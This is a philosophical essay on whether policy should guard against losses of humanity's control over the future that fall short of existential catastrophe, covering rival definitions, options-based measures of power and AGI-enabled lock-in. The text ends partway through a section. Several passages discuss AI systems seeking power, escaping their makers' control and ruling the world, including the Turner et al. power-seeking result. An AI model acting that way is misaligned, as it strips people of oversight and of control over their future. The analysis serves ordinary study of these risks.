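# Should policy guard against losses of human control over the future that fall short of existential catastrophe?

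## The question, and where existential risk ends

Existential risks are risks of human extinction, or of some other event that would permanently destroy most of what humanity could become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002, and research on these risks deals mainly with nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Other events would fall short of that but still reduce people's control over the future. Control here means the joint capacity to keep several futures available, judge between them and bring about the one that people choose. Whether governments should guard against such losses, and how much they should give up to do so, is a question for moral philosophy as much as for policy.

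Whether any of the following three hypothetical cases is an existential catastrophe depends on the definition, and definitions in the literature differ. In the first, a tyranny takes over the whole world and falls after thirty years. In the second, a world order becomes permanent and makes every later century 5% worse than it would otherwise have been, though nobody starves and perhaps nobody notices the loss. In the third, a war brings down industrial civilisation everywhere, and the survivors have, say, a four in five chance of rebuilding it.

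### Expected value and the long term

Most writers in this field compare such cases by expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. By this measure, a 5% chance of losing the whole future is exactly as bad as the certainty of losing 5% of it. Not everyone accepts that a gamble and a sure loss can be equal in this way. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) allows anyone who prefers another rule for evaluating uncertain prospects to substitute it wherever she writes "expected value".

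Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future are a main consideration in what we should do now. Strong longtermism holds that they are the most important consideration in the most important decisions. Longtermism rests on a moral premise, that future people count as much as people alive today, and an empirical one, that there may be a great many of them. Ord notes in *The Precipice* (2020) that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he also gave a more modest figure of about a million years, the time humanity has left if it lasts as long as a typical species. If we use the modest figure, value every century equally, and count thirty years under tyranny as worthless, the tyranny destroys 0.003% of the future's value. The order that makes every century 5% worse destroys as much value as losing 50,000 years outright,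 which is more than 1,600 times as much as the tyranny destroys. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would consider the tyranny worse.

One can reject longtermism and still worry about loss of control. Greaves points out that how bad extinction would be depends on disputed questions in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. A totalist, who adds up the welfare of everybody who ever lives, will think extinction enormously bad. The implications are less clear on "person-affecting" views, which hold, roughly, that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. But Greaves thinks that even people who doubt that extinction would be so terrible are likely to regard a totalitarian takeover backed by advanced technology as a catastrophe.

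### Where Bostrom draws the line

The case for setting extinction apart owes much to Derek Parfit, who in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and civilisation may have nearly all of its history ahead of it. This reasoning depends on the odds of rebuilding. If the survivors had only a one in ten chance, the 99% war would already have destroyed nine tenths of the expected future, and most of the loss would lie between peace and the 99% war, where Parfit expected most people to place it.

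In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to bring about "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe occurs when either of these outcomes actually happens. A loss that leaves people alive qualifies only if it is both permanent and drastic, which excludes any loss that is temporary or slight.

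He classifies harms by scope and severity. A harm's scope may be personal, local, global, trans-generational (affecting many generations) or pan-generational (affecting all or nearly all generations to come). Its severity may be imperceptible, endurable or crushing, where a crushing harm kills people or drastically and permanently lowers their quality of life. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing. The thirty-year tyranny is crushing for many of its victims, but its scope is only global. The 5% order is pan-generational but endurable. The collapse is crushing and trans-generational, with a one-in-five chance of becoming existential.

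Bostrom distinguishes four classes of existential risk. He relies on the concept of technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off.
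- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is hopelessly and incurably bad.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them permanently.

Three of these leave human beings alive, at least for a time, so many of the worst losses of control are already existential. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. They place the catastrophe at the takeover, not the eruption, because from then on it was only a matter of time before something wiped people out. Ord calls such a regime a "world in chains". An existential loss need not look like a disaster. In a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, Michael Aird collects Ord's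 quieter examples, including a world that fixes a single fundamentalist religion in place for ever and a world that never recognises some important form of injustice.

Ord excludes from existential risk those risks that "fall short of this bar", such as new dark ages for humanity or the natural world. These would be terrible, but they would not permanently destroy humanity's potential.

The boundary also depends on how great one thinks humanity's potential is. Ord holds that if humanity could go far beyond its present state, then fixing the present state forever would be an existential catastrophe. For anyone who thinks the future could be many times better than today, an order that held the world at 5% below today's standard would therefore be one too. The loss in the opening case is far milder, because each century falls only 5% short of what it would otherwise have achieved.

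Perhaps little remains to guard against once the existential cases are set aside. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested this about lock-in, the fixing of some feature of the long-run future such as who rules or by what values. The commenter argued that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, and so would be existential catastrophes. The commenter granted that this claim depends heavily on the word "most", and took one possible exception from the post: a universe split evenly between a civilisation that will use its share well and one that will not. That split would lose about half of the future's potential value, which few people would ordinarily call a lesser loss, yet it is not obviously existential.

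### What falls outside

The remaining losses of control are of three kinds. Temporary losses end with most of the future still ahead, as with the tyranny that falls. Permanent partial losses take only part of what the future could have held, as with the 5% order. Convergence Analysis uses the label "non-existential trajectory changes" for futures that lose some but not the vast majority of their potential, and Aird adds that "non-existential" does not mean "not important". The third kind may grow into existential losses, as the collapse would if the survivors failed to rebuild.

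Ord's notion of a risk factor applies to losses that may grow. A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without being one itself. One measures it by estimating how much total existential risk would fall without it, much as epidemiologists estimate how much disease would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord's main example, in the interview with Fitch, is war between great powers. He said that ruling it out for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk. Since he puts the total at about one in six, that is more than one and a half percentage points. The tenth and the one in six are his judgements, not measurements. He also named mass unemployment, because of the policies that distressed nations might adopt, and climate change, which he thinks matters more as a risk factor than as a direct threat.

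An event can belong to more than one of these groups, and the risk of catastrophe it adds can matter far more than its direct harm. Suppose the thirty-year tyranny also raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, say because its rulers build weapons that outlast them. In a million-year future, that is an expected loss of 10,000 years, compared with the thirty lost directly to the tyranny. Someone who cares only about existential catastrophe would have ample reason to prevent such a tyranny, without any new principle. It is harder to justify a policy against permanent partial losses, or one that gives temporary losses weight for the sake of the long-term future when they don't change the odds of catastrophe.

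### The three cases under rival definitions

Bostrom's definition is hard to apply to tyrannies that might end. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. Denying that this is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, since the reasons for avoiding it are the same. But calling it one would be odd if humanity later escaped, because the loss would not have been permanent. They instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. If the takeover leaves a 10% chance of full recovery, the takeover itself removes nine tenths of the expected value. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost. An escape multiplies expected value, and they call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe".

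Five years later, Ord returned to the language of potential and defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. He includes cases where a remote chance of recovery remains. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague, saying only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The two parts of that phrase set different thresholds, since a loss of 60% satisfies "the greater part" but hardly "very little remains".

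Greaves objects to the word "potential" in the definition. If it means the value of the best future still possible, then a tyranny with a 1% chance of overthrow destroys almost none of it, because the best future is still possible. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the definition excludes the scenarios people fear, in which humanity acts less well than that. She argues that the reading that works is expected value, in which case the definition may as well use that term.

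She separates definitions that judge after the event, by the value actually lost, from definitions that judge before it, by the expected value lost. Judging afterwards has an awkward consequence. Helping a stranger across the road might, by altering who is later born, lead to a permanent tyranny a century on, and the kindness would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves does not think this fatal, but she prefers to judge beforehand. In her notation an event C is an existential catastrophe if

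E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

The left side is the drop in expected value that C would cause. The bracket on the right is the drop if humanity went immediately and painlessly extinct (X), and α is the threshold, for which Greaves thinks 90% and 50% are both reasonable. The probabilities p are those the available evidence supports. To get p_C, one asks what would probably happen as a result of C and ignores what C would merely be a sign of. Her example is a dictatorship whose inner circle alone knows that it can never fall. When the public finds out, prospects look far worse, but the catastrophe was the takeover, not the discovery.

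She then adds a permanence condition. Without it, the term "existential catastrophe" could apply to a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and life then goes back to normal. The condition limits the term to events that lower expected welfare across the whole of the future.

Applied to the opening cases, with the assumption that a rebuilt civilisation would be as good as the old one and a failed recovery worth nothing, the definitions give these verdicts:

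| Definition | Tyranny that falls after thirty years | Order that makes every century 5% worse | Collapse with a four-in-five chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | No, once it has fallen; unclear while it stands | No: permanent but not drastic | Only if recovery fails |
| Ord | Yes, if escape was only a remote chance | No | No, while recovery is likely |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Yes, if the objective chance of escape was small | No: 5% of expected value | No: 20% of expected value |
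| Greaves, judging afterwards | No | No | Only if recovery fails |
| Greaves, preferred definition | Yes, if the evidence made escape unlikely | No: 5% of expected value | No: 20% of expected value |

Only the 5% order gets the same answer under every definition. Whether the tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what the world looked like when it took power, and even the two expected-value definitions can give different answers. If a regime has a fatal weakness that no outsider could detect, its rise is not an existential catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, which uses objective probabilities, but it is under Greaves's, which uses the probabilities that the evidence supports. A government cannot know in advance that a tyranny will fall after thirty years, so it cannot choose to guard against that kind and ignore the permanent kind. It faces a takeover with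 some chance of lasting, and the larger that chance, the more its precautions are ordinary existential risk reduction.

The threshold also determines how large a non-existential loss can be. Under a 90% threshold, an event that permanently destroyed 80% of the future's value would count as one.

### Maxipok, and what a policy of avoidance has to assume

Bostrom accompanies his definition with a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Every option leaves some risk of extinction, so maximin would recommend little more than enjoying the time left. He also calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best, because there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. Taken strictly, maxipok gives no weight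 to the 5% order, and gives weight to the tyranny only so far as it changes the odds of something worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes maxipok on the ground that many actions can shape the long-term future in ways other than changing the risk of existential catastrophe.

People can oppose thirty years of tyranny without a theory of the long term. A policy of avoiding lesser losses of control for the sake of the future needs more justification, and it is hard to defend if any of these premises fails.

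1. Control over the future is worth having. People who had lost it might still live pleasantly, and people who kept it might choose badly, so a defender has to explain what goes missing along with it.
2. The loss can last. A 5% loss that fades after two centuries costs the equivalent of ten years.
3. People can foresee the effects, at least in their general direction. Helping the stranger across the road might lead to tyranny, but so might walking past, and nobody can make policy out of that.
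4. The loss is large enough to compete with extinction risk for money and attention. In expected value, a certain and permanent loss of 5% matches five percentage points of extinction risk. If the same loss has only one chance in a hundred of happening, it matches a twentieth of a point.
5. Precautions do not cost more than they save. Ord conceded to Fitch that institutions determined never to fail even once might overreach without anyone recognising it, and diminish humanity's potential in a different way. A world authority strong enough to stop every would-be tyrant would itself be a prize for one.

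## What control over the future is, and why it might matter

Control over the future has three parts: options, judgement, and the power to carry out a choice. The first premise, that this control is worth having, depends on what each part contributes.

People can lose options, judgement and power separately. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010), a survey of how economists measure freedom of choice, describes Jill, a new graduate who becomes a teacher. Her society may have taken away options by ruling out most other occupations as unsuitable for women, including civil engineering, which she would have preferred. A village chieftain may have distorted her judgement by pressing her to adopt his preferences. Or an official may have left her no power by choosing for her.

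Humanity could lose control in the same ways. A war that used up the easily mined metals and fuels would remove options. A state that decided what everyone could read would damage people's judgement, even if every option stayed open. And people might see a better course but be unable to take it, because no government can act alone and no agreement between governments holds.

### Bostrom's four conditions

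In the 2013 paper that defines existential catastrophe, Bostrom also describes where humanity should hope to get to. He thinks our understanding of value may be badly confused, so he recommends aiming for a position from which our descendants could choose well, whatever they then choose. That position has four conditions:

- far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement;
- far greater ability to solve problems of global coordination;
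- far greater technological capability and physical resources;
- values that the journey has not corrupted, and has improved if possible.

In Bostrom's account, coordination and capability widen the set of options. Better judgement helps people predict what each option would involve, and sound values make them more likely to want the good ones. "Judgement" in the three-part analysis therefore covers both knowledge and values. Coordination is as much a part of power as of options, since humanity cannot choose a treaty that every country wants but none would keep.

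More of one capacity is not always an improvement. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who grants humanity any future it asks for. Humanity would then have complete power and unlimited options, but could still choose a dismal future that looked best at the time. He also compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. One ball might be a technology that lets any individual cause mass destruction and against which there is no defence. A civilisation that drew it before learning to coordinate would not last. He thinks the atomic bomb could have been such a ball, but it requires fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make.

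### Measuring a set of options

The simplest measure of freedom is the number of options a person has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived it from three axioms, which Foster sets out:

- Any two sets that contain a single option provide equal freedom.
- Adding a second option to a single one increases freedom.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one that they share, does not change which set provides more freedom.

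Together, these three axioms allow sets to be ranked only by size. The third extends the other two from sets of one or two options to sets of any size, so a larger set always provides more freedom than a smaller one, and sets of equal size provide the same amount. Foster attributes this result mainly to the first axiom, under which a set containing only famine provides as much freedom as a set containing only peace.

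Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a set now and will pick one thing from it later. They regard a set as at least as good as any of its subsets, and they may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. Kreps proved that one can explain such behaviour as if these people were uncertain about their future tastes. One can write the value of a set A as

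V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s),

where s runs over the tastes people might turn out to have, p(s) is the probability of each, and the maximum is over the options x in A. Suppose our descendants are equally likely to want a single world government or a world of independent states, and value what they want at 1 and the alternative at 0. A world in which only one of these is possible has a value of 0.5, and a world in which both are possible has a value of 1. Foster notes that if every ranking of the options is equally likely, an average of this kind can reduce to the plain count. Counting options therefore suits somebody who knows nothing about what future people will want.

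Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, devised a similar measure in a study of AI agents, though it applies to any agent. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their model an agent moves between states of the world, and a goal R gives each state a reward. The POWER of a state s (they use capitals for the formal quantity) is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

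Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards, and E averages over many possible goals. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front converts the total reward into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3.

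The same arithmetic works for any number of options. Suppose humanity can choose among n futures, each with a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best is worth less than x only if all n are, which has probability xⁿ, so the best is worth n/(n+1) on average. Going from three options to one lowers that average from 0.75 to 0.5, while going from ten to nine lowers it from 0.909 to 0.900. The first loss removes only twice as many options as the second but reduces the average value of the best by more than 27 times as much. A government that wanted to protect control would worry much more about losing the last few alternatives than about a slight narrowing of a wide choice.

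### What the numbers leave out

These figures assume that the values of different futures are independent. Ten futures under the same ruling family may differ in little that matters, and if their values rose and fell together exactly, the best of the ten would average only 0.5. The figures also assume that options disappear at random. If humanity loses the best of its ten futures, the best one left averages 0.818, and the loss is ten times the average loss when a future disappears at random. A regime that closes off alternatives starts with those that threaten it, which may include the best.

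Someone also has to decide which goals count. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the mix of goals one averages over, so if the only goal is to reach a dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. In their example, the state with more options has at least as much POWER under most mixes, but not all.

The largest assumption is that whoever chooses will choose well. Foster considers one menu where nature chooses at random and another where a mortal enemy chooses. The table applies these cases to the worked example.

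| Futures available | Chooser picks the best | Pick is random | Enemy picks the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Three | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Three, less one at random | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Three, less the worst | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Three, less the best | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

More options help a good chooser, make no difference to a random one, and do harm when an enemy chooses. So "keep as many futures open as possible" is good advice only for people who can expect to choose better than chance.

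### Whose control?

A dictator who takes over the world gains control. He can coordinate everybody by command, so he may have more options than a divided humanity ever had. Yet it would be odd to call this an increase in humanity's control just because the dictator is human.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, show how a measure can reflect this. They want AI systems to protect human power without having to know what anyone actually wants. They measure a person's power as the logarithm, to base 2, of the effective number of goals that the person can attain, so somebody who can reliably attain any of eight goals has three bits of power. They then combine the powers I of all individuals into a total,

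P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where ξ sets how strongly inequality counts. Take ξ = 1 and four people who can each attain eight goals. The total is 1. Now one of them seizes power and can attain a million goals, while the other three can attain one each. A plain sum of goals rises from 32 to over a million, but P falls to about −1.6. Adding an all-powerful person to a population leaves P unchanged, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises it, provided that the weaker does not overtake the stronger.

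The formula is suitable only for comparing distributions within a fixed population, because adding anyone with finite power lowers the total. It also starts from what each person can attain, but people might have hundreds of careers, homes and religions open to them and still be unable to change their civilisation's course together. Control over the future is a joint capacity that depends on procedures such as elections, treaties and open debate, through which many people's judgements affect what happens. It can shrink because one person captures those procedures or because they stop working for anyone.

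A binding constitution can be defensible even though, like a dictatorship, it takes options away from later generations who never agreed to it. As the table shows, removing the worst of three futures makes no difference to a wise generation, but it raises the result from 0.5 to 0.63 for a generation that chooses at random and from 0.25 to 0.5 for one that falls under hostile rule. These gains depend on the framers knowing which option is the worst. If they ban the best by mistake, a wise generation's result falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The safest choices to ban are those that would prevent any further choice, such as a vote to abolish all future votes. A constitution can also be made slow and difficult to amend, but not impossible, so that successors can correct the framers' mistakes. Dictators also say that they restrict people for their own protection, but people living under such a constitution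 can revise its restrictions.

### Does anybody steer history now?

There may not be much control to lose. Nobody chose the industrial revolution or the size of today's population. Both resulted from a vast number of decisions that people made for other reasons, and states and firms that held back lost out to competitors. Humanity may also have survived the invention of nuclear weapons partly by luck, because fissile material happens to be scarce.

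The worked example can include this doubt. Let q be the probability that humanity both identifies the best available future and brings it about, and suppose that otherwise it gets one at random. The expected value is then

1/2 + q × (n/(n+1) − 1/2).

With ten futures and q = 0.1, that comes to 0.541. All of humanity's control adds only 0.041 to what pure drift would produce, so little would be lost without it.

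But q is not zero. Governments and health workers eradicated smallpox, and under a treaty, almost every country has phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Both required only the ability to notice a danger and act on it together, not a plan for history. Humanity could also do worse than drift. With ten futures available, drift is worth 0.5 on average, while a ruler who wanted the worst would bring about 0.09.

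The strongest reply is that people can lose the chance to gain control they do not yet have. If there is one chance in four that later generations raise q to 0.9, a permanent loss of control today loses an expected value of about 0.12, three times the value of the control humanity has now. Bostrom mentions one reason to think coordination could grow, the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city states to nation states and international bodies. That trend may not continue, and larger political units have often grown by conquest. The doubt about steering therefore weakens any argument that treats control as something humanity already has, but it has much less effect on the argument for protecting humanity's chance to acquire it.

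### A guardian that always chooses well

Suppose an all-powerful guardian, whether a person, a council or a machine, takes charge of the future and always picks the best option. With ten futures available, the outcome is worth 0.909, more than humans would achieve at any q below 1. Has humanity lost anything?

Humanity under an AI guardian has certainly lost power, but how much depends on how the guardian works. One kind would help people attain whatever goals they chose. Heitzig and Potham include the AI system's behaviour when they calculate which goals a person can attain, so by their measure this guardian would increase human power. Another kind would bring about the same excellent future whatever people wanted. People could then attain only the goal it had picked for them, and by the same measure their power would be the logarithm of one, which is zero.

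Many people would object to the guardian even if it never made a mistake. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave one reason in an interview with the online magazine Persuasion. He said that to the Romans, a person was unfree if he had a master, even a kind and gentle one. A slave with such a master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master permits it. Pettit's own theory of freedom, republicanism, holds that people are unfree whenever somebody else has an unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it.

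People worry about masters partly because masters may change their minds. The example assumes this away, but in reality nobody could verify in advance that a guardian would always choose well. Even so, someone who cares only about outcomes might accept a considerable risk of failure. Suppose that a failed guardian produces a future worth nothing. If humans on their own would have q = 0.4, their future is worth 0.664, and handing over control is the better choice as long as the chance of failure is below 27%. If humans would eventually reach q = 0.9, the limit drops to 4.5%. For anyone who reasons this way, the case against a guardian depends mostly on how good humanity could become at choosing.

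### Control as a means to good outcomes

Bostrom gives the main argument for control as a means. Since we may be deeply wrong about what is valuable, he thinks it is very important to preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He thinks the best available way to make a valuable future more likely is to have a future humanity with great powers and an inclination to use them wisely. This approach has an advantage over any policy that aims at a particular future, because it doesn't require anyone to know today which future is best.

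Everything then depends on whether humanity is inclined to use power wisely, and it may not be. People have used their collective power to enslave and exterminate each other, and a generation with corrupted values would use a wide range of options badly. On this view, it would be right to take control from such a generation if someone better could have it.

A defender of control can answer that humanity needs less wisdom than the objection supposes. People who can't predict which of three futures is best may still recognise it once they have lived in it. If they can try all three and return to the one they prefer, they end up with 0.75 on average without any foresight. To do this, they need honest memory, freedom to complain and the ability to turn back. The answer fails if a choice is irreversible, or if people come to like a bad arrangement by living under it.

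### Control as valuable in itself

Others think that governing ourselves matters apart from its results. Foster argues that even if Jill ends up in the job she would have chosen freely, we may think less of the outcome because someone else picked it. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, has a related idea about humanity as a whole. He describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the pursuit of justice and knowledge, particular cultural traditions, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. He thinks the shape of human history matters beyond the quality of life at each moment, as the shape of a person's life does. A guardian could make every century pleasant and still end that project, because people would no longer be carrying it out.

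The argument from personal autonomy is hard to apply to a whole species. Jill makes most of the decisions in her own life. An equal say in humanity's course would be about one eight-billionth for each person alive today, and most people have less. They would hardly notice losing it, so it is hard to see why personal autonomy would make it very valuable. Future people also do not choose the world they are born into, whoever rules it. Advocates of human control can reply that belonging to a self-governing community is a good people hold in common rather than in individual shares, just as citizens value their country's independence although no single vote decides an election. But that does not settle how much of everyone's welfare it would be right to give up for this good.

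The strength of the argument also depends on the sort of loss. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) discusses a critic who would replace Pettit's ideal with non-subordination, which means "having no other individual as master". By that standard, a world dictator wrongs everyone under him, but a civilisation that drifts because its institutions have stopped working may subordinate nobody, since no one's will rules it. People who value control because it prevents subordination therefore have strong grounds to resist tyrants and guardians, but weaker grounds to prevent drift unless it also leads to bad outcomes.

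### Successors who might do better

Some people would welcome handing control of the future to other minds, including artificial ones, if those minds were wiser and kinder than we are. Every generation hands over control to people who will not share all its values, and parents do not usually regard their children's independence as a disaster. If consciousness, understanding and goodness are what matter, it seems arbitrary to insist that only humans should be in charge.

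Bostrom's definitions allow for this view. By "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of the biological species match what is valuable. He adds that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. In this broad sense, a peaceful transfer of power to admirable successors would not be a loss of humanity's control, though it would be close to a total loss for people who use "humanity" to mean only human beings.

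But successors have to be better in the right ways. Bostrom warns that intelligence may be necessary for a valuable future but is not enough. Machines could replace biological minds and build a rich and capable civilisation while having no experiences, with nobody there to benefit. Successors who were individually admirable might still ruin their prospects collectively. He describes machine intelligences caught in harmful economic and evolutionary competition, and colonists who burn up cosmic resources in a race to reach them first. People alive at the handover could also have claims of their own, which would still hold however excellent their replacements were.

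Humans would also have to work out which successors deserved the future before giving it to them, and that takes judgement and the power to refuse. Someone who believes in worthy successors therefore has reason to protect human control until that decision is made, unless humans are so likely to decide badly that almost any successor would be an improvement. Delay need not do much harm. Bostrom thinks getting the arrangement right matters far more than reaching it soon, and he calls even a delay of several million years brief. But delay does little harm only if humanity survives it with its judgement intact.

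## How values, institutions and power could become fixed

A loss of control matters much for the long term only if it lasts. The 5% order was assumed to be permanent, but real governments and moral codes have kept changing, so anyone who fears a permanent one has to explain what would stop it from changing. Most explanations depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

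### Lock-in and path-dependence

The fullest account is the research organisation Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if how it will turn out is notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. By this standard, human extinction is a lock-in, and so is the moment when independent groups set off for the stars in different directions, if that makes global coordination permanently impossible.

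They worry most about a narrower case, global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt values from outside it. A lock-in that eventually ends can still count if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is.

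This definition depends on what will probably happen rather than on what anyone is able to do. Ord instead describes lock-in as key aspects of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it requires deciding whose abilities count. The rulers of a stable order might be able to abolish it but never want to, perhaps because someone designed them that way. The three writers admit that their definition does not distinguish a society that rashly froze somebody's current opinions from a thoughtful one that rarely changes its mind because it has already considered the arguments.

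*Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines lock-in more loosely, as some feature of the world becoming stable for centuries or longer. A 300-year regime would qualify, though it would take up only 0.03% of a million-year future.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls the definition of "lock-in" by Finnveden and his co-authors the best he knows, but he prefers to avoid the term. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in the cases that worry him most, people with power keep choosing the same thing. There is also no sharp line between a "significant" fall in uncertainty and a lesser one. A society can also keep changing after a decisive moment. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change a great deal, yet which country had won might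 still affect how well the future went.

He therefore looks for persistent path-dependence, which requires three things of an effect:

- It could easily have failed to occur, had history gone differently.
- In expectation, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life.
- It changes how valuable we should expect civilisation to be, even in the very distant future.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. If the whole world settled permanently on one of two equally good languages, the change would fail this condition, because it would last without making the future predictably better or worse. Some people doubt that anything except preventing extinction can meet the condition, but still want to prevent AI systems from taking over. MacAskill finds these views hard to defend together, because AI systems that displaced humanity would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone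 who thinks such a takeover would be bad for the long term is therefore judging one surviving civilisation to be worse than another.

### An institution that enforces its founding values

MacAskill's leading mechanism, which he takes from Finnveden and his co-authors, starts with a single dominant power that wants its constitution to last for ever. Once AGI exists, that power could proceed in four steps:

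1. It creates an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, either by letting it run the country or by making all military and police systems obey the constitution and refer disputes to it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. From time to time it reloads the original, which checks whether the working versions have kept to their goal while they went on learning.

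It is as if Americans could bring back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever judges disagreed about what the US constitution meant. Two countries could similarly bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's AI systems would obey it.

The storage step relies on ordinary engineering. Suppose each copy of a piece of information independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03%. With eleven, it is less than one in two billion. Repairing or replacing copies as they become damaged keeps the risk low over very long periods.

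Natural disasters would probably not end such an institution either. Ord puts natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that constant rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving natural risks for a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect an AI-run institution to do much better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, but computers can run on nuclear power.

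Loyalty is the harder part, because nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its makers intend. The three authors argue that this problem would be easier for a dominant institution than for AI developers in general. The institution would need AI of only roughly human ability, with values that only had to be close to the founders'. The AI could also be slow and expensive, because the institution could forbid anyone to use a faster rival. If people fail to solve even this version of the problem, the authors expect AI systems that nobody controls to end up ruling the world, so humans would still lack control.

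Most of their claims are about feasibility. They are especially confident that somebody could build a civilisation that stayed stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could give up growth and new technology altogether. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. But they do not claim that anyone will try to build such a society.

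### Rulers and successors who do not change

Regimes and moral views have always ended partly because the people who upheld them died. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Medicine that stopped ageing might keep a human ruler in power almost as effectively.

It is unclear how much difference this would make on its own. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. This suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons, so long life would matter far more to a ruler who had already dealt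 with those other threats.

A regime could also outlast its founders by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most of the minds people create after AGI to be artificial, and he expects their makers to choose what those minds want. A dictator might then not need secret police, because his subjects would sincerely support him.

This could happen in a free society too. The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances when older scientists die and a new generation with better ideas replaces them. Moral progress may work similarly, and if so, it could stop once each generation can decide what the next will believe. If people had been able to do this in 1700, they might have passed on their acceptance of slavery.

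People might also alter their own minds to make their values permanent. A believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, a party member could choose permanent loyalty to prove his devotion, and social pressure might push ordinary people to fix whatever views were respectable at the time. Some of these changes would be hard to undo because the person would resist undoing them. For example, someone who wants to obey a teacher, and wants to go on wanting it, will refuse any treatment that would restore his independence. This matters for the long term mainly if such people hold power for a very long time.

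### Fewer shocks and fewer rivals

New technology has repeatedly upset existing social orders. Farming favoured hierarchies, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. At technological maturity there would be no major inventions left to make, and invention might slow long before then. Better forecasting would also make rulers less likely to lose power through a simple mistake.

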